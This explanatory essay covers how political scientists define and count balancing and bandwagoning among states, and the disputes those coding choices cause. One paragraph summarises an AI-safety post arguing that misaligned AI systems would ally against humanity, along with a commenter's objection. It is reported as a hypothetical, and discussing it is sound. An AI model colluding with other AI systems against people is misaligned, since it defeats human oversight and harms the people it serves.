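# How Studies Count Balancing and Bandwagoning, and Why the Counts Disagree

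## What balancing and bandwagoning mean and how they are counted

Balancing and bandwagoning are two ways a state can respond to a stronger or more dangerous one. A state balances when it opposes the other state, usually by allying with others who also fear it. It bandwagons when it aligns with the other state, out of fear or in the hope of sharing its gains. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union balanced against Nazi Germany in the Second World War. Several East European governments drew closer to Germany during the 1930s. The political scientist Stephen Walt, whose work started much of the counting, treats those moves as bandwagoning.

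Scholars of international relations have disputed for decades whether balancing or bandwagoning is more common. Several have tallied past cases, but their results conflict, largely because they counted different things.

### Anarchy and the fear of a hegemon

The argument begins with anarchy, the field's term for the absence of a government above states that could protect them or enforce the promises they make to one another. McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, argues that under anarchy a state can never be certain what its neighbours intend, so it cannot rely on their goodwill to survive and must find the means to defend itself.

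A state can balance by building up its own forces, which scholars call internal balancing, or by combining with other states, called external balancing. For most counts, an alliance is a written agreement in which states make promises about military conduct. Alignment is looser and covers any expectation of support, with or without a treaty.

Great powers, roughly the states in the top rank militarily, matter most in this literature. McCallion uses this definition and counts the United States, China and Russia as great powers today. The nineteenth-century historian Leopold von Ranke required a great power to be able to hold out against all the others combined, which hardly any state has ever been able to do. A great power becomes a hegemonic threat when it is strong enough to come close to dominating all the others in its system. That system may be the whole world or a single region. The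 Middle East has no great powers, but its regional powers compete with and fear one another in much the same way.

The familiar case for balancing comes from European history. The Habsburgs, France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany in both world wars all tried to dominate the continent, and a coalition defeated each attempt. McCallion follows an older tradition in concluding that balancing is the reason no state has ever founded a universal empire. But these outcomes don't show how many states stood aside, or joined the would-be hegemon for a time, before the winning coalition formed.

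### Waltz's proposition

Kenneth Waltz gave the claim its modern form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that balance-of-power politics prevails wherever just two conditions are met: the order is anarchic, and the units in it wish to survive. In his account, leaders don't have to admire or seek a balance of power, and they can run democracies or monarchies.

A state that joins the stronger side strengthens a power that could later turn on it, and must trust that power to treat it well. On the weaker side, its help is worth more and its partners are less able to harm it. Waltz contrasted this with a contest for the leadership of a political party, where the losers do well to rally to the winner because losing does not put their lives at risk, as it does among states. He wrote that "secondary states, if they are free to choose, flock to the weaker side" (quoted in Walt,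 *Testing theories of alliance formation*, 1988).

Waltz attached two conditions to that claim. He said that states join the weaker side if they are free to choose, and that they are safer there if the coalition becomes strong enough to deter an attack. A small country that borders a much stronger state and has no ally within reach may meet neither condition. If it gives in to its neighbor, someone testing Waltz's claim has to decide whether the case counts against the claim or falls outside it.

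A study that tallies the decisions of individual states tests an inference from Waltz's theory more than the theory itself. Christensen and Snyder, in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, point out that the theory concerns properties of the international system, such as the recurrence of wars and of balances, while many scholars who use it want to explain what particular states do. Balances could keep forming even if most states hesitated, so long as enough of them resisted in the end. A. F. K. Organski, looking back over 150 years of international history, disputed the system-level claim too and held that balances of power "are the exception, not the rule."

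Walt, in *The origins of alliances*, still expected states to balance, but against threat rather than power alone. In his account, they ally against the state that most endangers them, judged by its power, nearness, capacity to attack and apparent intentions.

A threatened state has options besides balancing by alliance and bandwagoning. It may arm alone. It may pass the buck, leaving others to oppose the threat. Or it may hide, by declaring neutrality, withdrawing from the dispute or keeping quiet. These responses are easy to overlook because they often produce no treaty.

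### What goes into a count

Iran in 1946, a case in Walt's 1988 article, shows how much a coder has to decide before recording any numbers. Soviet troops had entered northern Iran during the war and stayed after the British and the Americans left. The prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, first tried conciliation. He went to Moscow in March, agreed to an oil concession tied to a Soviet withdrawal, negotiated with the breakaway governments in Azerbaijan and the Kurdish region, and in August invited three members of the Tudeh, Iran's communist party, into his cabinet. By late September he was considering a sharp change in policy. In October the Shah ordered him to remove the Tudeh ministers, and the two men then restored control of Azerbaijan while asking Washington for help.

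To record in a table whether Iran balanced, a researcher needs a definition of balancing, a set of cases, a source of alliance data, a target for each alliance and a way of turning the entries into a rate.

The definition takes the form of a coding rule, a written instruction for assigning an event to a category. If the rule is that a state balances when it opposes the strongest state in the world, Iran did the opposite, because it moved toward the United States, which in 1950 produced about 40% of gross world product, compared with the Soviet Union's 13.5%. If the rule refers to the most threatening state, Iran balanced. Coders also have to decide how to classify the summer of concessions. Walt regards the cabinet posts as probably a tactical move, but a coder who considered events only up to August might well have recorded "accommodation."

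How a researcher selects cases determines whether the episode is counted at all. Iran signed no alliance with the United States in 1946, so a study of alliances that states formed will omit the episode, while a study of opportunities, meaning occasions on which a state faced a threat and could have balanced, will include it. Region and period also matter. Walt's book draws on alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, where there were many medium-sized states and two distant superpowers offering help, and a rate from there may not hold in eighteenth-century Europe.

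What a coder can observe depends on the data source. A coder using a list of treaties would date Iran's alignment with the West against Moscow to 1955, when Iran joined the Baghdad Pact with Turkey, Iraq, Pakistan and Britain, but a coder using a diplomatic history would date it to 1946.

The coder must also judge which actor an alliance opposes, known as the target. Treaties seldom name an enemy. Western governments meant the Baghdad Pact as a barrier to the Soviet Union, but Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, treated it as a move against Egypt. A coder who accepts the Western governments' view will classify the treaty differently from one who accepts Nasser's.

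Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), a study of five centuries of coalitions, shows how much the choice of cases and targets can change the result. Great powers often allied against a state threatening to dominate Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. The stronger the sea power was relative to the others, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it. States allied with it more often than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that sea powers frighten other great powers less because they want access to markets more than they want those powers' territory. On this view, the absence of a coalition against the United States after the Cold War is unsurprising, though many scholars had treated it as a puzzle for balance-of-power theory.

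The rate depends heavily on the denominator. In an invented example, ten states face the same threatening power. Four ally against it, one joins it, two build up their armies without seeking allies, and three stay neutral.

- Counting only the states that chose a side, balancing wins by four to one, a rate of 80%.
- Counting all ten opportunities, the rate is 40%.
- If arming alone also counts as balancing, it is 60%.
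- If only alliances count, but a second coder decides that two of the four balancers had really allied against some other neighbour, it is 20%.

Nobody in this example has made a factual error. Readers of a published rate need to know which of these calculations produced it, because "states usually balance" could be a fair description of the first result but misleading for the last.

### Why the answer matters

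Governments act on beliefs about which side other states will take, and they have been harmed by mistaken ones. France went to war with Prussia in 1870 confident that Austria-Hungary would soon join the French side. Austria-Hungary stayed neutral, and a central part of the French plan failed.

During the Cold War, American leaders mostly feared that weakness would set off bandwagoning. On 7 April 1954 a reporter asked President Dwight Eisenhower to explain the strategic importance of Indochina, where France was fighting communist-led forces. His answer, in the American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference* (1954), included the "falling domino" principle, that when the first domino in a row is knocked over, the last will soon fall too. He mentioned Burma, Thailand and Indonesia among the countries that might follow. Eisenhower was not predicting bandwagoning in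 every case, since a country can fall to invasion or revolt without choosing a side. He came closer to predicting it when he said that if Japan lost the region as a trading area, it would have to turn toward the communist countries in order to live.

American officials voiced the same worry for thirty years. In 1953 the National Security Council warned that allies who doubted American ability or will to counter the Soviet Union would be strongly tempted by neutralism. Strictly, neutralism is hiding rather than bandwagoning, but officials rarely separated the two. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state for most of the 1960s, defended the American commitment in Vietnam by arguing that the whole structure of peace depended on the worth of an American pledge. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan argued that if the United States could not defend itself in Central America, "our credibility will collapse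 and our alliances will crumble." Soviet officials reasoned similarly, expecting each shift of power in their favour to make the next gain easier.

If threatened states mostly balance, much of this was needless. The two views lead to opposite forecasts of the same event. General Bernard Rogers, a former commander of NATO forces in Europe, predicted that withdrawing 100,000 American troops would lead the European allies to start accommodating the Soviet bloc. The balancing view implies that the Europeans, facing the same threat with less help, would do more for their own defence.

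Randall Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) describes the worldviews behind such forecasts. In the bandwagoning view, everything is connected and a small local upset can spread through the whole system, so no commitment is safe to drop. In the balancing view, the world consists of many separate regional balances that correct themselves, so a prudent power can limit its commitments to places where its core interests are at stake. Walt drew the balancing conclusion from his own findings and judged the burden of protecting American security relatively light.

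Walt's Iranian case shows how hard it is to settle the matter with a single episode. The United States announced on 28 October 1946 that it would sell Iran military equipment, eleven days after the Shah had ordered the Tudeh ministers out. Walt infers from this sequence that Iran resisted without waiting for a firm American promise. But he also notes that several historians credit the American ambassador, George Allen, who had been privately pressing Qavam to act since 11 October. If they are right, American reassurance did matter. Such disputes are one reason to study many cases and to have a defensible way of counting them.

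The policy debate has continued since the end of the Cold War. McCallion, who favours a smaller American role abroad, expects adversaries to unite against the United States if it pursues global dominance, while those he calls primacists think such dominance can be stable.

Some writers on AI safety now also reason from how rivals behave. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues that AI systems with goals their developers did not intend would combine against humanity even if those goals conflicted with one another, as colonisers from hostile nations have combined to exploit native peoples. Ruthenis says the powerful can bargain with each other faster and more fully than with the weak, so they reach deals that leave the weak out. A commenter under the post disagreed about the history, saying that the colonial powers mostly fought one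 another and native peoples picked sides.

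## Choosing what will count as balancing

A coding rule for balancing must specify which actor a state has to oppose and which actions count as opposing it. Waltz and Walt disagree about the actor. Schweller rejects Walt's account of bandwagoning, and other writers have expanded the list of actions to include votes at the United Nations.

### The strongest state or the most threatening one

Waltz defined balancing and bandwagoning by power. A state balances when it joins the weaker of two coalitions and bandwagons when it joins the stronger. According to Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Waltz's 1979 book brought the word "bandwagoning" into the study of alliances, and Waltz meant it as the exact opposite of balancing.

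Defining balancing as joining the weaker side suits a coder, because anyone can check strength against figures for output, population and armed forces without establishing what a government feared. But the coder still has to choose a date at which to measure strength. Mussolini took Italy into the Second World War in June 1940 on what he believed was the winning side, but that side was the weaker one once the United States had entered the war. A coder who measures strength in 1940 will record Italy as bandwagoning, while one who compares the full wartime coalitions will record it as balancing, which misrepresents Mussolini's intention.

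The Cold War creates a larger problem for Waltz's definition. Walt pointed out in *The Origins of Alliances* that the United States and its allies had considerably greater capabilities than the Soviet Union and its allies. Read literally, the definition implies that Britain, France, West Germany and Japan were bandwagoning, though their governments presented their alliances as resistance to Moscow.

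Walt defined balancing as "allying with others against the prevailing threat" and bandwagoning as "alignment with the source of danger." Under these definitions, the same four countries balanced. He argued that the definitions also help explain why the coalitions that won the two world wars grew larger than necessary, and that they explain how a state chooses between equally strong potential partners, since it can ally with the one it considers less dangerous.

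The drawback is that a coder must now judge intentions as they appeared at the time. Schweller recounts a dispute over the 1930s that depended on such a judgment. Robert Kaufman argued that Hitler had given ample warning of his aims, so the slow response of Britain and France counts against Walt's theory. Walt answered that Hitler's intentions remained ambiguous until the Munich agreement of September 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after Germany occupied Prague in March 1939. The same events show two great powers failing to balance for six years if the threat began in 1933, but balancing within weeks if it began in March 1939. Some critics go further and charge that such flexible terms protect realism, the school of thought to which both Waltz and Walt belong, from refutation.

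### Bandwagoning for gain

Waltz and Walt both treat bandwagoning as the opposite of balancing. Schweller thinks this is a mistake, because states do the two things for different reasons. A state balances to keep what it has, and only when it faces a threat. It usually bandwagons to get something it wants, which it can do without being threatened.

Schweller first argues from ordinary English. People who climb on a bandwagon join the side that looks likely to win, often gladly. He therefore prefers Waltz's wording, joining the stronger coalition, to Walt's. He would call giving in to a threat "capitulation."

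The wording of a definition affects which events a coder can record. In 1508, France, Spain and Austria allied in the League of Cambrai to divide up Venice's territories. In 1670, Charles II of England agreed to join Louis XIV in attacking the Dutch, in return for £225,000 a year and land around the Scheldt estuary. Schweller codes both as bandwagoning. Neither fits easily into a scheme in which coders start with a threatened state and record how it responded.

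He also describes states that seek safety on the stronger side when neither side is especially dangerous. During the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701, Italians did not much like either the Bourbons or the Habsburgs, but they went over to the Habsburgs after the Habsburg army beat the French at Chiari. Relative power explains that choice, and a coder looking for the "source of danger" would not find one.

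Walt's definition of bandwagoning changed. In an early article he gave two motives for it, to divert an attack and to share the spoils of victory, and cited Italy's declaration of war on France in 1940 as an example of the second. He later described bandwagoning as an accommodation to pressure, in which the weaker state makes lopsided concessions and accepts a subordinate role. Schweller observes that further on in the same chapter, Walt wrote that strictly speaking, only a voluntary move to the winning side qualifies. A coder who used the early article would count Italy as bandwagoning, but one who used the description of unequal concessions might not.

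Schweller divides bandwagoning for gain according to what the stronger side wants. "Jackal" bandwagoning means joining a rising state that seeks to overturn the existing order, as Mussolini did. "Piling on" means joining a stronger coalition that defends the existing order. He expects jackal bandwagoning to make the international system less stable and piling on to make it more stable. If he is right, a single total for bandwagoning combines behaviours with opposite effects.

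Schweller's scheme requires the coder to know why a government acted, and the record is often ambiguous. Stalin took territory under his 1939 pact with Hitler, and Schweller accepts that such gains also give a lesser power the strength to resist its partner later. He also asks whether the Soviet Union was bandwagoning to divert an attack or passing the buck to Britain and France, and suggests that the two aims may be the same. A coder cannot determine the motive from the text of a treaty. Schweller believes that bandwagoning is more common than Waltz or Walt suggests. His cases range from the Italian Wars to the Second World War, but he chose them as illustrations, so they show that states repeatedly join the strong for profit, not how often they do so.

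### Arming alone and enemies at home

A count confined to alliances will miss internal balancing by a state that had no available partner or preferred to rely on its own army. But governments buy weapons for many reasons. Around 2005, some analysts saw the European Union's efforts to build up its military capacity as resistance to American power. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, thought a major motive was that many Europeans believed Washington would take them seriously only if they had more force to contribute. They added that an abrupt American withdrawal might give other powers more reason to arm, whereas it should give them less if they were arming against the United States. A coder who counts arms build-ups as balancing therefore needs some evidence of the intended opponent. Levy and Thompson leave build-ups out of their count.

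Steven David extended the idea to threats inside a state. In Schweller's summary of his account, leaders in much of the Third World face domestic as well as foreign enemies, and they may appease a hostile great power to deal with the more dangerous enemies it is backing. David called this "omnibalancing" and gave Egypt's turn to the United States and Ethiopia's turn to the Soviet Union in the 1970s as examples. Schweller considers this consistent with Walt's general claim, since these leaders still act against the greatest danger to their survival. But it makes the coding much looser, because once domestic rivals qualify as the threat, a coder can record an alignment with a hostile foreign power as balancing.

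### Soft balancing

By 2004–05 the United States accounted for more than 47% of the world's military spending. China, France, Germany, India and Russia had not formed an alliance against it or significantly raised their military budgets. By the usual definitions, great powers had largely stopped balancing against the strongest state.

Paul (2005), in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, argued instead that if balancing means restraining a dominant state's power and threatening behaviour, the theory should include means other than arms and alliances. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, listed international institutions, economic statecraft and diplomatic arrangements as such means. He wrote that major powers were using them to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies without directly challenging American military superiority. He warned that soft balancing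 could become a basis for hard, or military, balancing if the United States continued to act aggressively and alone.

Paul's version is narrower than Pape's list of tools. He describes limited diplomatic coalitions, especially at the United Nations, whose members imply that they might upgrade their cooperation later. He expects them under three conditions:

- The dominant state's power and military behaviour cause growing concern but do not yet seriously challenge the sovereignty of the other major powers.
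- The dominant state supplies economic and security benefits that the others cannot easily replace.
- It cannot easily retaliate, because the opposition is not overt or does not challenge it by military means.

His first case is the Kosovo crisis of 1999. Russia and China threatened to veto any Security Council resolution authorising force against Yugoslavia. After NATO began bombing without authorisation, they proposed a resolution demanding a halt, which the Council rejected by twelve votes to three. Russia also suspended its cooperation with NATO and held military exercises with four former Soviet republics.

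In his second case, France, Germany and Russia declared in March 2003 that they would block a resolution authorising war on Iraq. France and Germany had also delayed a NATO plan to help defend Turkey. Paul concedes that these efforts did not prevent either war. He argues that the opposition over Iraq made the invasion less legitimate and made it harder for Washington to recruit peacekeepers.

### Relabelling ordinary diplomacy

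Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander disagreed with Paul and Pape in the same 2005 debate. They argued that much so-called soft balancing was typical diplomatic friction, which had also occurred before the United States became the only superpower. Brooks and Wohlforth gave examples from the decade after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of gold from the American Treasury to undermine the international monetary system, and the main European allies refused to help in Vietnam. These disputes were serious, but they did not make the allies geopolitical rivals of the United States.

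Brooks and Wohlforth list four reasons other than balancing why a state might obstruct a superpower: economic gain, security problems in its own region, bargaining over a particular policy it disagrees with, and its leaders' pursuit of votes at home. They argue that an action counts as soft balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful, and only if the state reasonably expected it to reduce the danger that American power poses to its security. In practice, they suggest checking whether the policy does anything substantial to constrain the United States and what else the government was willing to give up for it.

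They applied these checks to the four cases that supporters of the idea cited most often, including Iraq, and found no discernible role for soft balancing in any of them. Their account of French policy is the most damaging to Paul's. In late 2002 France was preparing to possibly join the war, and its officers discussed with the American command a contribution of about 15,000 troops. When President Jacques Chirac learned in January 2003 that the United States would invade whatever the weapons inspectors found, his government proposed that the Americans skip a second resolution. France would then voice disapproval but otherwise stand aside. The Bush administration refused because the British prime minister, Tony Blair, needed the resolution for domestic reasons. On this account, France had tried to avoid the showdown at the Security Council.

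Brooks and Wohlforth think France was trying to preserve the importance of the Security Council, where it has a veto. If the Council had approved the Iraq war, that policy would have helped to legitimise an expansion of American power. Paul reads Chirac's talk of counterweights to the United States as evidence of balancing, but leaders have several reasons to talk that way, including to appeal to an audience at home.

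The standard is demanding. Governments also sign military treaties for economic, regional and domestic reasons, and a coder who records every alliance against a threatening state does not usually ask whether each member would have joined against a weaker opponent. Applying the standard only to diplomacy would therefore bias a count towards hard balancing. There is still a good reason to require more evidence for soft balancing. A speech or a vote is weaker evidence of fear on its own, because it may involve little of the expense and risk that come with an army or a promise to fight.

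### How far the term can stretch

Brooks and Wohlforth are objecting to what Sartori (1970), in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics*, called conceptual stretching. A concept has a list of properties that a case must possess, and a longer list means fewer cases qualify. A scholar who wants to cover more cases can shorten the list openly and accept that the concept is now less informative about each one. Mair (2008) describes this as lightening a concept so that it can travel farther. Stretching happens when the scholar adds new cases without shortening the list, so that readers go on attaching the old meaning to events that don't fit it. Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, treat the need to adapt categories as a normal part of extending a theory, so applying a term to new cases is not objectionable in itself.

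Balancing in its older sense has roughly three properties. A state fears for its security because of another's power or threatening conduct, it responds with military means, and the response makes the other state less able to harm it. Soft balancing drops the military means. Paul's first condition also weakens the requirement of fear, since he says the major powers did not believe the United States threatened their survival. If the opposition only embarrasses the dominant state, it also lacks the third property, because that state is no less able to do harm.

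Without its link to balance-of-power theory, soft balancing means only that one state is obstructing another. That category is usable, but it doesn't support the inferences that make "balancing" an alarming word. When Austria and Russia allied against Napoleon, other governments could reasonably expect war. A veto threat over Iraq doesn't justify that expectation unless the reasons behind it are similar. Brooks and Wohlforth say that without the theory, soft balancing is just a "portentous-sounding term" for policy disputes and bargaining.

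Sartori's approach suggests defining a broad category, such as efforts to constrain a dangerous state, and counting hard and soft balancing as separate kinds within it. Adding the soft cases to a total of alliances and reporting that states "usually balance" would stretch the concept of balancing.

### The defenders' reply and newer definitions

Paul, He and Wivel (2025), in *Soft balancing in the regions*, answer that soft balancing differs from everyday friction because it is concerted. It requires states to use institutions, diplomacy or sanctions deliberately and consistently over time to constrain a threatening power and make its conduct less legitimate. The three scholars also object to critics dismissing soft balancing because it often fails, since hard balancing fails too. But they concede that the first generation of scholars defined the term too loosely, and that many later ones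 used it without defining it or offering a way to measure it.

Paul's own wording has changed. In 2004 he included limited arms build-ups and joint military exercises. The definition in his 2018 book, which Paul and colleagues quote, covers international institutions, informal diplomatic understandings and economic sanctions, and does not mention arms. Russia's exercises in 1999 fit the 2004 wording better, while Western sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014 fit the 2018 definition better.

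Sanctions also show how hard it is to separate soft balancing from other policies. Paul and colleagues write that a powerful state may impose sanctions to punish a weaker one or to signal disapproval, and that this need not be soft balancing. A page later they say that governments often use sanctions to show displeasure and that soft balancing has similar aims. Together, the two passages give little help to someone coding a particular set of sanctions.

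Meanwhile, scholars have applied the term "soft balancing" to more actors and periods. In *Soft Balancing in the Americas*, Friedman and Long (2015) use it for Latin American opposition to United States interventions from 1898 onwards, when the United States dominated a region but not the world. Their case is stronger than most on one of Brooks and Wohlforth's points, because they credit the campaign with a lasting change in American policy on military intervention from the 1930s. Other studies apply the term to small states' resistance to China, or to Turkey's obstruction of cooperation between the European Union and NATO, although Turkey belongs to NATO.

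The 2025 articles broaden the term further. Anders Wivel calls the way European Union members bind one another through shared rules a soft balancing "model" of governance, so the balancers and their targets belong to the same organisation. Oya Dursun-Özkanca, writing on central Asia, includes "cheap-talk" diplomacy among the smaller states' methods and finds that great powers use soft balancing to establish spheres of influence. Brooks and Wohlforth had said explicitly that soft balancing could not consist of symbolic action, so some of this behaviour would not qualify under their criteria.

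Studies also disagree about whether hedging counts as balancing. A state hedges when it keeps up ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either. Renato Cruz de Castro, whose work Paul and colleagues cite, counts hedging on the American alliance as one part of the Philippines' soft balancing against China under President Rodrigo Duterte, from 2016 to 2022. A 2020 article by Wondeuk Cho and Sangsook Lee treats hedging and soft balancing as separate policies, describing Vietnam as moving from the first to the second. The same conduct could therefore count as balancing in one dataset and fall into a different category in another.

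Kai He has proposed sorting these strategies by whose power they change. Positive balancing strengthens the state itself, and negative balancing undermines its rival. He expects states to choose positive balancing more often as they feel more threatened. This distinction is clearer for coders than the one between hard and soft balancing, though they would still need evidence of a government's motive for undermining a rival.

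These choices could also change the apparent trend over time. Paul places the main periods of soft balancing in 1815–53 and 1991–2010, and describes 1890–1914, 1919–39 and 1945–91 as eras of intense hard balancing. If he is right, counting soft balancing would raise the rate of balancing most in the calmer periods, when alliances and arms races were less common.

### Six states under five definitions

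In an invented example, A is the strongest state and B the most threatening. They are rivals, and B is weaker than A. Six smaller states respond:

- C fears A's strength and allies against it with a distant country that has no tie to B.
- D, which fears B, allies with A against it.
- E builds up its own forces along its border with B.
- F joins B in return for a share of any territory B conquers.
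- G obstructs A's proposals in international bodies.
- H stays out.

The first three columns of the table count only alliances. The fourth adds arming to Walt's definition, and the fifth adds soft balancing to Waltz's.

| State | Waltz | Walt | Schweller | Walt plus arming | Waltz plus soft balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Balances | Neither | Balances | Neither | Balances |
| D | Bandwagons | Balances | Unclear | Balances | Bandwagons |
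| E | Neither | Neither | Neither | Balances | Neither |
| F | Unclear | Bandwagons | Bandwagons | Bandwagons | Unclear |
| G | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Balances or unclear |
| H | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| **Total balancing** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| **Total bandwagoning** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total unclear** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| **Total neither** | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

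Waltz's and Walt's definitions give the same number of balancers and the same number of bandwagoners, but no state is a balancer under both or a bandwagoner under both. D is the only bandwagoner in Waltz's column and the only balancer in Walt's. If C had allied with B instead of with a distant country, it would still balance under Waltz's definition but would bandwagon under Walt's.

D is unclear for Schweller because it has joined the stronger side, like a bandwagoner, but for protection, like a balancer. F has joined the weaker side, which is balancing in Waltz's sense, but it wants plunder and may never act against A. In the Walt columns, F bandwagons because it has aligned with the source of danger. A coder who required the pressure and unequal concessions in Walt's later description might mark F unclear there as well.

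G counts as balancing if using institutions to frustrate A's policies is enough, as Pape's description suggests. Paul would also ask whether G was acting with others. Brooks and Wohlforth would ask whether G would have done the same if A had been weak, which we can't tell from the example.

A coder who counts opposition to either A or B, whether by alliance, arms or diplomacy, could report that C, D, E and G all balanced. That would raise the rate from one state in six to four in six, with two of the four opposing A and the other two B.

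## Checking that the definition could be proved wrong: Vasquez's charge and the replies

Several definitions of balancing are in use, each with its own theory, so almost any behaviour can look like support for one of the theories. In the invented example of six states, C behaved as Waltz would expect, D as Walt would and F as Schweller would. If support for any of these theories counts as support for realism, all three cases support realism, even though D did the opposite of what Waltz predicts and F did the opposite of what Walt predicts.

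Vasquez (1997), in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs*, argued that research on balancing had reached this point. In his view, realists kept changing the theory, would not say which version had to fail before they gave up the approach, added new propositions to explain away flaws, and had produced few strong findings. The *American Political Science Review* published his article with replies from Waltz, Walt, Schweller, Christensen and Snyder, and Colin and Miriam Fendius Elman. Vasquez expanded the argument and answered the replies the following year.

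### Lakatos's test for a series of theories

Vasquez took his standard from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Karl Popper had argued that a scientific theory must rule out some observations, and that scientists should reject the theory if they observe something it rules out. In a 1970 essay, Lakatos replied that a scientist can rescue any theory from contrary evidence by adding an assumption or reinterpreting a term. He therefore proposed judging a series of theories, each a revision of the one before, by what the revisions achieve.

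A revision to a theory is progressive if it predicts something new and unexpected and observers then confirm at least part of the prediction. Otherwise it is degenerating. In the 1840s, astronomers could not reconcile the orbit of Uranus with Newton's theory. Two of them proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus and calculated where that planet should be. In 1846, observers found Neptune close to the predicted position. If the two astronomers had said only that something must be disturbing Uranus, they would have protected Newton's theory without predicting anything new.

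The prediction has to be new. The evidence that led a scholar to revise a theory cannot also test the revision, because the scholar already knew the result.

Lakatos left no checklist, so Vasquez drew up four signs that a series of theories is degenerating:

- Scholars revise the theory mainly by introducing or redefining concepts in a way that explains away contrary evidence.
- The revision points to no new facts beyond the evidence that prompted it.
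- None of its new content has passed a test.
- After several such revisions, the family of theories predicts contradictory outcomes, which makes it likely that at least one member will pass any test.

Vasquez considered the sign about contradictory outcomes crucial, though it owes less to Lakatos than the others do. He compared this to a bet on the terms "Heads, I win; tails, you lose." He said that scholars who share an approach may disagree, but that their theories should mostly make different predictions rather than opposite ones. His example of opposite predictions was that realists had held both that war is likely when one side is much stronger and that it is likely when the sides are about equal.

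Several replies challenged the standard itself. Walt (1997), in *The Progressive Power of Realism*, objected that historians and philosophers of science had largely rejected Lakatos's model, and that a revision which solves a puzzle is an advance even if it leads to no other new facts. Elman and Elman (1997), in *Lakatos and Neorealism*, welcomed Vasquez's attempt to apply Lakatos's criteria but said he had misstated them. Waltz also accused Vasquez of distorting Lakatos. Waltz argued that scholars rely on theory to establish what the facts are, so a failed prediction cannot settle whether to reject a theory, and that a theory should ultimately be judged by how well it explains, not how well it predicts.

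Vasquez answered that political scientists still relied on Lakatos, and that he was borrowing only a rule for handling revisions, not Lakatos's account of how science has progressed. That answer is good enough for counting alliances, because the objection to testing a revision on the evidence that produced it doesn't depend on Lakatos. Walt's alternative is too generous, because a coder can always invent a category for an exception, and every new category would count as solving a puzzle.

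Waltz's argument has more force, because the same events do look different under different definitions, as the case of Iran in 1946 showed. But that is a reason to settle the definition before looking at the events. And if states seldom balance, even a good theory of why they balance explains little of their behavior.

### Walt's balance of threat

Vasquez objected to what happened after Waltz. Waltz had introduced anarchy and the structure of the international system as explanations. He had clearly predicted that states would balance and had treated bandwagoning as the opposite, so evidence could prove him wrong. Vasquez thought this could have been a progressive revision of older realism if the prediction had held up.

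Walt found that Middle Eastern states balanced against threats rather than against power as such, and he presented balance-of-threat theory as a refinement of balance-of-power theory. Vasquez asked why this should count as a refinement when it looked like a refutation. Waltz and Hans Morgenthau, the leading realist of the previous generation, held that the strongest state is always at least a potential threat, because nobody can be sure how it will use its strength. If states readily ally with the strongest power when it seems friendly, something is wrong with the reasoning that led Waltz to expect balancing.

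Vasquez found all four signs of degeneration here. Walt had introduced the balance of threat to explain why states were not behaving as Waltz had predicted, and in Vasquez's view the concept explained that behavior but predicted nothing else. Both theories counted as realism, so realism was now supported whether states allied against the strongest state, as Waltz predicted, or with it against a more threatening one, as Walt predicted. Vasquez also thought that "balance of threat" sounded so much like "balance of power" that readers overlooked how much the theory had changed.

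As an example of where this could lead, Vasquez cited a 1997 study of American policy after the Cold War by Michael Mastanduno, another realist. Mastanduno found that the major powers' behaviour on security fitted Walt's theory better than Waltz's. He also found that the United States pursued economic advantage over its competitors with little regard for its security strategy, and he took this as support for balance-of-power theory. Vasquez objected that a Marxist or a mercantilist would have predicted the same economic conduct, and that calling it balancing stretched the word to cover any pursuit of self-interest. But he credited Mastanduno with being candid about the security evidence. Mastanduno had written that the longer American predominance lasted, the more urgently realists would have to reconsider the logic of balancing.

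Walt replied that his theory did yield new facts. He cited the failure of states to balance against the United States during the Cold War, and of East European states to balance against Germany and the Soviet Union in the 1930s. Vasquez dismissed both as more cases of states not balancing against power, which Walt had introduced the concept of threat to explain.

Vasquez's standard seems too strict here. Walt first set out his rule for the Middle East, so it could have failed in Europe or Iran, and its success there would be some evidence for it. By Vasquez's reasoning, no case of balancing against threat could ever count in Walt's favour.

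But success in a new region supports a theory only if the theory could have failed there, and Walt's is open to criticism on this point. He combined strength, intentions and other factors into a single idea of threat, and conceded that nobody can say in advance which will matter most in a given case. Legro and Moravcsik (1999), in *Is Anybody Still a Realist?*, concluded that the theory excludes almost no cause of balancing except irrational, altruistic or incoherent conduct. A coder can cite intentions when a state allies against a weak and distant country, and strength when it allies against a strong country that has made no hostile move. Walt's theory becomes testable when a researcher fixes the weight of each factor, or at least a way of ranking the threats, before finding out whom the state opposed.

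### Schweller's balance of interests

Vasquez asked what would follow if someone found that bandwagoning was more common than balancing. Waltz and Walt expected the reverse. Realists could treat the finding as a failure, or they could build another realist theory on it.

Vasquez argued that Schweller had taken the second course. In Schweller's "balance of interests" theory, some states want to expand and others want to keep what they have, and the expansionist states often bandwagon for gain. Balancing against power, balancing against threat and bandwagoning could now each confirm a version of realism. Vasquez remarked that Morgenthau would have been disturbed to find bandwagoning so common and would have blamed it on imprudent policy.

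Vasquez overstated Schweller's position by taking him to argue that bandwagoning is more common than balancing. Schweller replied that he had found bandwagoning more common than other scholars expected, but had not claimed to refute the proposition that balancing predominates.

Schweller (1997), in *New Realist Research on Alliances*, replied that history plainly shows states both balancing and bandwagoning, so the question is when they choose one or the other. He saw the recent work as adding the characteristics of individual states to Waltz's theory to explain foreign policy, and denied that it disconfirmed Waltz. Walt likewise thought Vasquez had mistaken ordinary disagreement among realists for degeneration.

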